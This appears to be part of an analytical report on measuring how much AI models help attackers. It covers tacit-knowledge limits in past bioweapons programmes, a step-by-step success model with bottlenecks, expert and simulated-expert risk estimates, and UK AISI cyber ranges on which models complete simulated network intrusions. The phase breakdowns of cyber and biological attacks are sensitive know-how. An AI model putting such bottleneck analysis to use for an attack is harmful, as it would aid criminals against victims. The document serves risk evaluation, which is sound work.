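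Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that retired weapons scientists sometimes underestimated how hard their work was. When she asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he said that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the process from beginning to end, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know. He finally admitted that it was less simple than he had thought, and former American scientists did the same. Her questions may have led them to that conclusion, but the story also suggests that an expert who lists the steps of a project from memory will leave out things he does without noticing.

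Past programmes may also have failed or stopped for non-technical reasons. Cross and Carus (2025) weigh technology against military usefulness and bureaucratic factors in explaining why states adopt biological weapons. A general who sees no use for a weapon may let a programme lapse even if its scientists could have finished it. All of this history predates language models, so it can show which skills were scarce but not whether a model can supply them.

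### Nuclear weapons design

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) used the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that nuclear design depends on tacit knowledge held by people. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would be uninvented in an important, though qualified, sense. Anyone who started again would be partly reinventing it, even with the old documents. A version of the argument in The Independent described reinvention as possible but much harder than people commonly think.

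Their qualified conclusion concerns how hard the design work would be to recover, and they don't show that a new programme would fail. Nuclear weapons also require more than skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists enriched uranium or plutonium, several kinds of scientist, processing plants, money, a site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Designers may have reason to think their own judgment irreplaceable, so their recollections need checking against the documents.

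According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a nuclear weapons programme has to get both material and skill, while for a biological one the main barrier is skill. But she also cites interview research from the 1990s which found that civilian physicists took five to ten years to become weapons physicists.

### Four problems for the arithmetic

Later steps may depend on how well someone did the earlier ones. The product model counts each step as a success or a failure, but work can pass one step and still be poor enough to spoil the next. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that both the US and Soviet programmes had material that failed partway through the process, because each stage exposed it to new conditions. The forger has a mild version of this problem. If his painting is slightly wrong for the period, the specialist will ask harder questions, and answers that would have been enough for a better painting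 may not satisfy her.

This affects how testers should read a score on a single step. Model A in the worked example had a 0.6 chance at each of two bottlenecks, which brought the skilled attacker's overall chance to 15.5%. Suppose testers measured the 0.6 at the later bottleneck using good work from the earlier steps, and it falls to 0.2 when that work is poor. If half of the attacker's work is poor, the average is 0.4 and his overall chance drops to 10.3%. It would drop further for a less careful attacker.

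Errors may also stay hidden. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, describes how someone in an improvised laboratory might not learn for weeks, if ever, why his work had failed. The 64% chance from twenty attempts at a 5% step holds only if he can tell which attempt worked. If he can't, and has to carry one forward at random, his chance is still 5%. A model that could only pick out the successful attempt, without improving any of them, would therefore raise his chance almost 13-fold.

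Aum did have some evidence that its first product was ineffective, but released it anyway. The product had no effect on test animals, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of illness.

Joining the steps is also a skill in itself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says people underestimate how hard it is to keep a whole programme aligned over time, with the right skills and supplies at each stage. She thinks secret programmes are especially bad at this, since the measures that hide them from the police also keep their members from learning from each other. Fear of discovery can also undo finished work. In 1990, after the police arrested three Aum leaders over a land fraud, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

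An analyst can include joining the steps as an eleventh step. If the skilled attacker has a 0.1 chance of joining them, his overall chance of success with Model A falls from 15.5% to about 1.5%. The uplift multiple is still 144, because the same 0.1 applies with and without the model. But if the model also raised that chance from 0.1 to 0.3, the multiple would triple, and tests of the ten listed steps would not show the increase.

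The last difficulty is that an attacker may not know which step he is missing, or whether the advice he gets about it is any good. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that users without enough knowledge of the field "will be unable to evaluate the accuracy of AI‑generated guidance and solutions". She adds that even correct instructions don't provide laboratory skills or the expertise to adjust for local conditions. George Mason University (2024) summarises a related point of hers, that people need new expertise to solve the problems that new tools, including AI, create.

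The product model assumes that the attacker can judge the help he gets, and in the worked example Model A lost most of its value to him when he couldn't. Trials in which a model's wrong answers mislead novices are a direct sign of the same problem.

Aum's failure shows how hard it can be to identify the step that went wrong. Danzig's team had years to work on the question and access to the people involved, and Bleek still calls the causes somewhat ambiguous. The cult itself had little hope of working out which step to fix. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

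### How far the problems reach

Most of these examples come from biology, where living material varies and results come slowly. Network intrusions divide into separate steps much more cleanly. An intruder who steals a password finds out in seconds whether it works, and it works just as well for anyone else. The intruders in Hutchins and colleagues' example could reuse their exploit three months later. A copied program is identical to the original, whereas the Soviet institute couldn't produce the same weapon at a second factory even with samples and protocols.

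Even in a computer intrusion, the steps don't separate perfectly. A program that runs on the intruder's own machine may fail on the target's, and defenders who have noticed him may watch him instead of removing him, so he can continue for weeks without knowing that an earlier step went wrong. But he can usually test his tools easily before he uses them, and a failure often produces an error message.

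Criminals also buy and sell single steps. Some specialise in breaking into company networks and sell the access to others, and some ransomware developers lease their software to affiliates who carry out the attacks. The trade is good evidence that these steps are separate, because the buyer has to be able to check what he bought and use it without the seller present. If an attacker can already buy a step, a model that supplies it mainly saves him the price and the risk of dealing with another criminal. Someone without money or contacts would gain more.

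Models may also help join the steps together. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, a commentary, argues that AI agents can make planning, troubleshooting and coordination easier and cheaper, though it says there is no public evidence of an agent independently starting a biological weapons project. The claim is easier to believe in computing, where models did much of the work of joining steps in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A single assistant that followed a project from the start would also avoid some of the losses that occur when one team hands over to another. But it would know only what people told it and could be misled, since Aum's leaders, for example, would probably have told it that the project was going well.

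Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center think that language models and biological software can already help users troubleshoot laboratory work and can substitute for knowledge that was once tacit and took decades to acquire. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this treats tacit knowledge as tips that somebody could write down. She agrees that some of it is like that, and that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but says people can pass on other parts only by working side by side for a long time. The two sides disagree about how much of this knowledge can't be written down and how much simply hasn't been. She wants researchers to settle the question by observing what scientists can and can't do with AI tools. That seems right, although a study of trained scientists would reveal little about beginners who can't tell good advice from bad.

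### When a step can count as a unit

The cases suggest four conditions under which an analyst can reasonably give a step its own number and change it without touching the others:

1. The attacker can find out quickly and cheaply whether the step has worked.
2. Someone else can use the result without help from the person who produced it.
3. Any result that passes the check serves the later steps about equally well.
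4. The attacker knows that he needs the step, and can judge the help he gets by checking either the advice or its result.

A stolen password meets all four conditions. The forger's letters meet the second, since anyone can put them in an envelope, but he can't check the French. He could show them to someone who reads French, but then he would again have an accomplice who might talk. Or he could ask a second model and hope that it doesn't make the same mistakes. The anthrax weapon that the Soviet institute sent to Stepnogorsk failed the second condition badly.

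Where the conditions fail, the analyst can merge the dependent steps into one and estimate the attacker's chance of completing it with and without the model. Testers would then have to start from the kind of work the attacker would really produce, and leave him to notice the mistakes. A merged step is slower and more expensive to test, and merging enough steps means testing the whole project. The analyst can probably keep the steps separate for much of a network intrusion, but may have to merge several stages of biological work, especially where they all depend on a single practical skill.

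## Identifying bottleneck steps from incident records and expert estimates

The chances in the ten-step example were invented. Analysts estimate real ones mainly by studying records of past attacks or by asking experts which steps would stop a given attacker. Most of this work concerns computer security, where there are thousands of recorded attacks.

### Early work on spam and biology

Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for bottlenecks across the whole spam trade. They gathered three months of spam for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, traced the websites behind it, and made more than 100 purchases to find out who processed the payments. Most of what a spammer needed was plentiful. A spammer who lost his web host, for example, could quickly and cheaply move to another. But a handful of banks processed the card payments for 95% of the goods,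 and a spammer who lost his bank would take much longer to replace it.

The researchers could assess each step by counting its suppliers and considering how easily a spammer could switch between them, without asking anyone how hard the step was. They found a limit on the whole trade that better-written spam would not have removed, which is close to a rate-limiting step in the Golden Gate Institute's sense. But their method only suits a business with customers, because it relies on test orders, which nobody can place with a terrorist group.

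The US National Academies relied on expert judgment in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a report for the Department of Defense. A committee considered a range of harmful things that synthetic biology might let people do, and for each one listed the bottlenecks and barriers and the developments that could reduce them. For example, one bottleneck to tampering with the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body, was how little anyone understood about it.

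The committee's lists contain no probabilities, so they can't be used in the product model, but readers can check them against later events. Anterola and colleagues cite the committee's observation that automated design, combined with miniature laboratory equipment, could let people test agents on a smaller scale, at lower cost and with less prior knowledge. They use it to support their view that the physical stages of a biological attack are getting easier.

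### What attack records leave out

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, from Google DeepMind, uses both incident records and expert estimates. The researchers choose a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. They then find the bottlenecks in each attack, select tests of whether a model can do those parts, and use the results to estimate how much cheaper the model makes the attack. They worry mainly that AI will make the expensive parts cheap, so that people with little money or skill can carry out attacks that once required a well-funded group.

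The records came from two parts of Google. Its Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by groups from more than 20 countries. Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in, supplied detailed reconstructions of attacks. The researchers picked seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
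- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which secretly intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code on a website to run in visitors' browsers

Mandiant's data provided a first list of bottlenecks for every attack type except cross-site scripting. The phishing bottlenecks were learning about the target, creating the malicious file or link, and delivering it. These steps make up most of a phishing attack, so the list hardly separates the bottlenecks from the other steps. The list for zero-day attacks is more informative. It includes finding the flaw, which takes deep expertise and a lot of time, keeping the flaw secret, and attacking before the software maker fixes it. A model that finds flaws quickly would help attackers with the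 first step but could make the other two harder, because defenders can use it too.

Records like Mandiant's mostly cover attacks that succeeded, or at least got far enough for somebody to notice. An attacker who gave up because he couldn't write the malware leaves no case file. A museum's file of the fakes it has bought has the same bias. Every forger in the file got past the paperwork somehow, so a reader might wrongly conclude that period French is no obstacle.

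The 12,000 attempts have a different weakness. They show where attackers thought AI might help, and people also ask for help with easy steps to save time. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, had similar trouble with data on attacks. They write in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often stay silent to protect their reputations. Figures on the chance of success at each step, for a given kind of attacker and defender, are rare.

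### Measuring bottlenecks by cost

The DeepMind researchers checked their first list by asking experts how much time and money each phase of an attack would take. They chose thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, and Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Ten offensive security experts from Google each assessed two attacks, giving a range of working days and money for each phase. They assumed that a security expert of average skill at Google was repeating the attack without AI. For seven attacks, two experts made estimates and could revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. For each of the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented anonymously.

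The researchers converted working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
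| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Without the SolarWinds attack, the average cost of actions on objectives, the third row, falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The order of the first two rows is probably more reliable, since weaponization and reconnaissance were each expensive in at least half of the attacks.

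Amdahl's law applies to these shares. If AI made weaponization free, the cost of an attack with the average shares would fall by a factor of 1.56. If reconnaissance were also free, the cost would fall by a factor of about 2.2 overall.

But cost is a poor guide to where an attacker would fail. Ten experienced forgers who all know French would probably estimate that a fake takes two months for the painting and an afternoon for the letters. By the 10% rule the letters would not be a bottleneck, even though they would stop a forger who doesn't know French. Similarly, the number of days a Google security expert needs for each phase doesn't show which phase would stop an amateur. The experts also estimated the least a sophisticated attacker might spend, but nobody made that estimate for a beginner.

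Under the 10% rule, every attack also has a bottleneck, because at least one of the seven phases must account for a seventh or more of the cost, even if the whole attack is easy. The rule ranks the phases within an attack, which is useful for deciding what to test first, but a defender can't use it to judge whether the attack is hard.

### How Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the costly steps

To test a model on these bottlenecks, the DeepMind researchers used 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests. The challenges were private, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. Each hid a piece of text, called a flag, that the model could reach only by solving a security problem. Some required exploiting a single flaw in one machine, while others required a longer operation across a simulated network or a way of avoiding detection. The model had 30 turns per challenge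 and could issue one command per turn.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, according to the latest version of the paper (12 in an earlier version). The model solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Many failures came from small errors in commands or from trying slight variations on a standard approach that wasn't working.

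By skill, it solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in information gathering and reconnaissance, and 6.25% in exploiting vulnerabilities. If each challenge belongs to one skill, the only counts that fit these percentages are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The last two scores would then depend on one solved challenge each, and solving one more would have doubled either score.

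The model was best at operational security, which the researchers point out matters mainly in installation and in command and control. In their cost survey, those two phases were the cheapest part of an average attack, at under 10% of its cost, so making them free would make the attack only 1.1 times cheaper. This fits the researchers' judgment that the model didn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

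They still argue that evaluators neglect evasion, and the costs in the survey may understate its value. Staying hidden takes little work compared with building a new exploit, but if defenders notice an attacker, he may lose all his progress. In the product model, slightly improving his chance of avoiding detection could be worth more than saving a lot of time elsewhere.

The scores themselves are now out of date, since they come from a fast, inexpensive model from early 2025 that was given few turns. By July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, leading models were solving about 93% of Cybench, a public set of 40 comparable security challenges.

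### Measuring bottlenecks by chance of success

In a December 2025 report, SaferAI's researchers estimated probabilities for nine models of attacks, which range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a state agency stealing aircraft designs. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each ATT&CK tactic.

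They first decided which of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK belonged in each model, leaving out a tactic if failing at it wouldn't clearly stop the attack. For each remaining tactic, they estimated the chance of success without AI, assuming the attacker had succeeded at the previous tactic. They used incident data from roughly the previous two to three years, much of it from before criminals used AI widely. One security expert reviewed each finished model. An attacker may use the same tactic several times, for example to move through several machines, but the model has a single estimate for all of those uses.

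To limit the work, the researchers didn't ask their experts about any step with an 85% or higher chance of success before AI. This is a workable test for steps that are not bottlenecks, because even a perfect model could multiply the chance at such a step by no more than 1.18. But four steps at 85% have a combined chance of 52%, so perfect help with all four would almost double the attacker's overall chance.

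Estimating how much AI changes the other steps was the hard part. The researchers linked each step to a benchmark, either Cybench or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that earned their finders a reward. For a given benchmark task, an expert imagined a criminal gang whose AI could solve that task and every easier one, then estimated the gang's chance of succeeding at the step. Each estimate included a best guess, a low and a high value, and the expert's confidence that the true chance lay in that range.

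The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts made their estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop, and then made them again. The experts covered only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company. That model required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, and the researchers say a study like this takes weeks or months.

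The experts' estimates varied widely in quality. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of his estimate without it, apparently because he had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities.

For the rest, the researchers simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and having it answer as each one. One human expert then reviewed all the results for implausible values. On the small-company attack, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some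 cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts seem adequate for estimating probabilities at individual steps but are poor at estimating the quantities that determine total harm.

The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The spread of results over many runs shows how uncertain the answer is. Each run uses only one expert because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about them all. Mixing experts within a run would average out their differences and make the answer look more certain than it is.

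### Which tactics gained most

With the best AI available in October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of SaferAI's nine models and fell in two, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies. It fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to cause friction for skilled attackers, and partly because of how the method averages estimates. A long tail of high values pulls up an average, and the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. The average could therefore fall even if nobody expected the typical attack to go worse for the attacker.

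The researchers then worked out how much each tactic contributed to the gain in the chance of success. Because the chances multiply, they compared the logarithms of the gains. If AI doubles the chance at one tactic and quadruples it at another, the first gets a third of the credit and the second two thirds. This suits the product model because it measures how much AI eases each step for that particular attacker.

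The report's summary names three tactics that gained most:

- initial access, or getting into the network
- execution, or running the attacker's code on the victim's machines
- impact, which in a ransomware attack means encrypting the files

The detailed results add two more, lateral movement (going from one machine to others) and privilege escalation (gaining administrator powers). The pattern was not consistent, since initial access was among the most important tactics in many of the models but went down in some.

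SaferAI's ranking differs from the DeepMind cost survey, where reconnaissance was the second most common bottleneck. In the SaferAI models that fix reconnaissance's chance of success at 100%, AI can't raise that chance. SaferAI reasoned that an attacker who fails at reconnaissance never starts the attack, so it counted those failures as fewer attempts. Both choices are reasonable. Reconnaissance takes a lot of work but hardly ever fails, so it's a bottleneck when measured by cost but not by chance of success. An evaluator who reads that a step is a "bottleneck" needs to know which measure the analyst used.

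SaferAI's researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models can help with relative questions, such as which defences to improve first. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could see where they disagree. The models leave out any response by defenders. Their caution about exact numbers seems right, and it probably applies to the ranking of tactics too, since eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts.

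### The gap between 0.084 and 0.60

Anterola and colleagues took the chances for a ransomware attack on a small company from SaferAI's report and multiplied them.

| Phase | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 0.60 |
| Execution | 0.50 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 |
| Collecting the data | 0.90 |
| Copying the data out | 0.85 |
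| Impact | 0.80 |
| Whole attack | 0.084 |

Their other figure, 0.60, comes from Claude Mythos Preview completing the simulated attack in six of ten runs. They call both figures estimates of the rate of completing the whole chain.

Luck can't explain the sevenfold gap, because if the true rate were 0.084, six or more successes in ten runs would happen only about once in 18,000 tries. But an earlier evaluation of the same model had three completions in ten, and three or more would happen about 5% of the time at that rate. The simulation's result is therefore uncertain too, though probably not by a factor of seven.

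Anterola and colleagues point out that SaferAI's chances of success are for a different attack, ransomware, in which AI helped most with initial access and execution. The simulated attack aimed to take over the whole network, and its hardest phases were lateral movement and copying the data out. When they varied the chances for those two phases, the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12. Even if both phases were certain to succeed, the product would be only 0.15, so the other phases must be part of the explanation.

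The start and end of the attack may explain more of the gap. Every run of the simulation uses the same route into the network. If that makes initial access nearly certain, the comparable product is 0.14. If the simulation also has no equivalent of encrypting the victim's files, the product is 0.17, and the gap shrinks from sevenfold to about 3.5-fold.

Retries could explain the rest of the gap. In the simulation, a model can spend 100 million tokens on one run, and the scoring doesn't require it to succeed at a phase on the first try. If SaferAI's probabilities describe a single try at each phase, the chance of completing the whole attack would be 0.47 with two independent tries per phase and 0.75 with three. The simulation's 0.60 lies between them. SaferAI's experts were supposed to allow for repeated uses of a tactic within an attack, but that is hard to do in one's head, and the researchers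 list it as a weakness.

Experts may also forget that their estimate for each step should assume success at the earlier steps. Imagine 100 gangs, of which 60 can do all seven of the phases that might fail and 40 can do none of them. An expert who considers each phase separately would correctly say that 60% of gangs can do it. Multiplying the seven estimates together gives 2.8%, although 60% of the gangs would finish. The probability should be 0.6 for the first phase and 1 for every later one, since any gang that got through the first can do the rest. SaferAI's researchers asked for probabilities conditional on success at the previous step, which should prevent this mistake, but they can't check whether the experts followed the instruction.

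The most basic problem is that the two numbers probably don't estimate the same quantity. One is for a gang of about ten experienced criminals attacking a real company, and the other is for an AI model working alone on a practice network. Anterola and colleagues don't say whether the gang's chances include help from AI. If the estimate assumes no AI help, part of the gap could mean that the model is better than the gang.

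Another comparison in the same paper suggests that multiplying the chances of success for each phase may give low results for long chains, even without AI. For each kind of attack, the authors assigned an overall chance of success without AI and separately multiplied the chances for its phases.

| Attack | Phases that can fail | Multiplied chance | Overall chance assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 2 | 10% | 10% |
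| Business email fraud | 3 | 16.8% | 17% |
| Ransomware against a small company | 6 | 3.7% | 20% |
| Intrusion into a large company | 7 | 8.4% | 50% |
| Zero-day attack on a well-defended organisation | 7 | 1.4% | 20% |
| Strategic attack by a state | 7 | 0.4% | 10% |

The two figures agree for short chains and diverge for long ones. This is weak evidence, because none of the figures are measurements and the overall chances were chosen to make total harm match an outside estimate of $500 billion a year. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. An expert who gives each of seven phases a 0.7 chance of success has implied an 8% chance for the whole attack, whether or not she believes that. To reach 60%, she would have to give each phase 0.93. Few people would sense how much the difference between 0.7 and 0.93 matters, so it would help to also ask experts for the chance that the whole attack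 succeeds and have them explain any mismatch.

Anterola and colleagues use 0.60 rather than 0.084 in their estimate of harm. They estimate that a model like Mythos Preview, open to the public through an ordinary online service, would add $67.9 billion a year to the worldwide cost of cybercrime, including $18 billion from intrusions into large companies. Using 0.084 would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion and the total to about $52 billion. They warn that all of these values are illustrative. Their main conclusion, that the added harm would be far above $1 billion a year, holds with either number.

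The choice matters less for uplift, because an expert's error cancels out if it is proportionally the same with and without the model. An analyst could therefore use step estimates to compare models or rank defences, and use a direct test, where one exists, to estimate the overall chance.

### Where there are no attacks to study

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological weapons but stopped before producing a numerical estimate. In cybersecurity, analysts can check their estimates of the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm against past incidents. There have been effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so experts would have to estimate all three by imagining events that have never occurred. More careful interviews could narrow the experts' disagreements, but nobody could check the resulting estimates against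 real attacks.

They divided a biological attack into six stages by the kind of obstacle in each. Information is the main obstacle at the planning stage. In the middle stages and at release, the main obstacles are physical work, tacit knowledge and controls on materials. Institutions that watch for such attacks make it hard to stay undetected. Most existing tests of AI models cover the planning stage, where scores are already near the maximum, and parts of one later stage. No agreed tests exist for the last physical stages.

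Several groups have asked biosecurity experts to judge hypothetical attackers, but Anterola and colleagues found no published exercise that estimates the chance of success at each stage, covers the whole chain, compares against a stated baseline and is accepted by several companies. So they describe what a future threshold should look like. It would apply when the 90th percentile of the simulated results for the attacker's overall chance of success reached, for example, twice the chance without AI, and when the gain came from the physical and tacit-knowledge stages rather than from planning alone.

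The history of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme is the nearest thing to an incident record in this field. It is better than Mandiant's files in one way: because the programme failed, its history offers evidence about what stopped a real group. However, it is a single case.

### Cost, repeatability and age

| Method | Cost | Whether outsiders can repeat it | Age of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
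| Purchases and measurement (Levchenko and colleagues) | Months of collecting data, and over 100 purchases | Yes, with effort | Three months of spam, before 2011 |
| Expert estimates of cost (*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*) | Ten experts, two attacks each | Partly: the cases are public, but the experts all worked at Google | Attacks from 2010 to 2023 |
| Expert panel on chances (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*) | Nine experts, 50 estimates each for one attack | Partly: another panel could give different answers | Incidents from the previous two to three years; AI scores from 2025 |
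| Simulated experts (the same report) | Low | Yes, given the instructions and the model | The same, but quick to update |
| Test on a simulated network (Anterola and colleagues) | Building the network, and computing time | Yes, for those with access to it | As recent as the model |

SaferAI used the expert panel for only one of the nine attacks because it was so expensive. The simulated experts cost little enough to use for all nine, and SaferAI planned to release the code so that anyone could rerun them. But getting the same answer twice from the same language model shows only that the method is stable. The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the nine real ones did, perhaps because a single model simulated all of them.

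Company case files are difficult for outsiders to check. Mandiant's data and the Pattern Labs challenges are both private. The challenges are deliberately withheld because publishing them would let future models learn the answers, but this means readers have to trust Google's account of which steps were hard.

Old data can mislead when attacks change. SaferAI's researchers note that the Cl0p ransomware group was known for both encrypting its victims' files and stealing copies, and now increasingly just steals them. An analyst working from older cases would count encryption as a necessary step and might overestimate the danger of a model that helps with it.

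AI capabilities also change. SaferAI's figures for the best AI models assumed a system that solved 55% of Cybench, far below the 93% that Anterola and colleagues report for July 2026. SaferAI's risk models allow for this because the experts also estimated what would happen if AI could do everything in the benchmarks, so an analyst can get a result for a stronger AI model without consulting them again. This works until a benchmark runs out of hard tasks. Cybench nearly has, and analysts can no longer use its scores to distinguish an AI model that just manages the hardest puzzle from one that could do far more. BountyBench scores still had room to rise in July 2026, but neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), which several of the nine attacks depend on.

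## Testing models on single steps and on whole chains

Cybench and similar benchmarks test one skill at a time, but an attack takes many. A tester can give a model the whole chain and record how far it gets, or test each step separately and supply a correct starting point every time. For the forger's project, the tester would ask the model to sell a fake to test the whole chain. To test only the letter-writing step, the tester would give the model a photograph of the finished painting and the facts of its invented history, then ask for the letters.

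A whole-chain test measures nothing after the first failure. In the worked example, Model A had a 0.3 chance of success at each of the eight ordinary steps. If the two bottlenecks came last and the model had one attempt at each step, it would reach them in about one run in 15,000, so testers would almost never see it attempt the steps that make it dangerous. Counting completed steps wouldn't fix this, because Model A would average 0.4 steps per run while Model B, which hardly helps the skilled attacker, would average 6.4. A test that started each step from correct earlier work would show Model A's 0.6 chance of success at each bottleneck.

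Step tests can also give earlier warning. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of ten steps completes the chain 0.6% of the time, and one with a 95% chance completes it 60% of the time. Someone who tested only the whole chain might see no completions from one model and regular completions from its successor.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used some designs that fall between single-step and whole-chain tests (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025). Its staff divide a challenge into checkpoints, because a pass or fail result shows little about progress. They also use automatic graders to read the logs of hundreds or thousands of runs and summarise where the agents got stuck. In other sessions, an expert gives the model hints between actions to find out what it needs to finish. These sessions are closer to how an attacker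 would use a model than either kind of automated test, but Ghanem describes the results as qualitative.

### The 32-step network attack

AISI's best-known test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network.

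Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten runs, and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. By the method Anterola and colleagues used, three completions in ten runs are compatible with a true completion rate of 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of 26% to 88%, so luck could explain some of the improvement.

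Mythos Preview's ten runs in April averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three finished runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, hardly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the gain came from the finished runs, as one would expect if the range had a hard stretch around the middle and the model usually finished once it got through. The averages can't prove this, because the seven runs may have stopped in very different places. The most likely places are the hard phases that Anterola and colleagues identified, lateral movement and copying the data out.

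Some of the unfinished runs may also have stopped only because they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

The same model did better on single skills. In April it solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, each of which tests one skill. By May, AISI reported that on every attempt it solved all six of the longest tasks in a similar set, which would take an expert eight hours or more. But small chances of failure at each step compound over a long chain. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 98.4% chance of success at each one to finish six runs in ten. At 96.3%, it would finish only three in ten.

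Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, shows how a test of a whole chain can miss a skill. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and Mythos Preview failed it in April. The model got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs. Starting the April model inside the industrial section might have shown whether it already had that skill.

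### What a partial run means for a human attacker

Users can hand over any step that a model completes alone. A model that averages 16 steps is therefore useful to someone whose bottlenecks fall within those steps, but not very useful to someone who could already do them. The average doesn't measure how the model would do on the steps it never reached, which may be the ones a more skilled intruder needs.

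A user can also do the step that the model usually fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.9 chance of getting through the first half of an attack, a 0.1 chance at one hard step, and a 0.9 chance of getting through the rest. Alone, it finishes the attack 8% of the time. With a user who can always do the hard step, they finish it 81% of the time. Testers could check for this by starting some runs just after the step where most runs fail, which would take little extra work once they had built the range.

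A model that completes the whole chain removes the need for a skilled user, but only for the steps in the test. The 32-step attack is still part of a longer project that includes getting into the network, staying unnoticed and making use of what the attacker takes. Ghanem says AISI assumes initial access because there are many ways to get it and AISI is more interested in what happens next. That is reasonable for a tester with limited time, but not every attacker can get in. Getting in becomes the only serious bottleneck for an attacker who can break into 5% of his targets and has a model that finishes the rest 60% of the time, which gives him an overall success rate of 3%.

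Even more people could carry out an attack when a publicly available model can complete the whole chain. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished the 32-step attack in one of ten runs when US and British government evaluators tested it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot later released the model's weights, so other people can run it on their own machines without Moonshot monitoring how they use it.

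### A harder network with no planned route

Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months on it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, which is still far above the earlier results.

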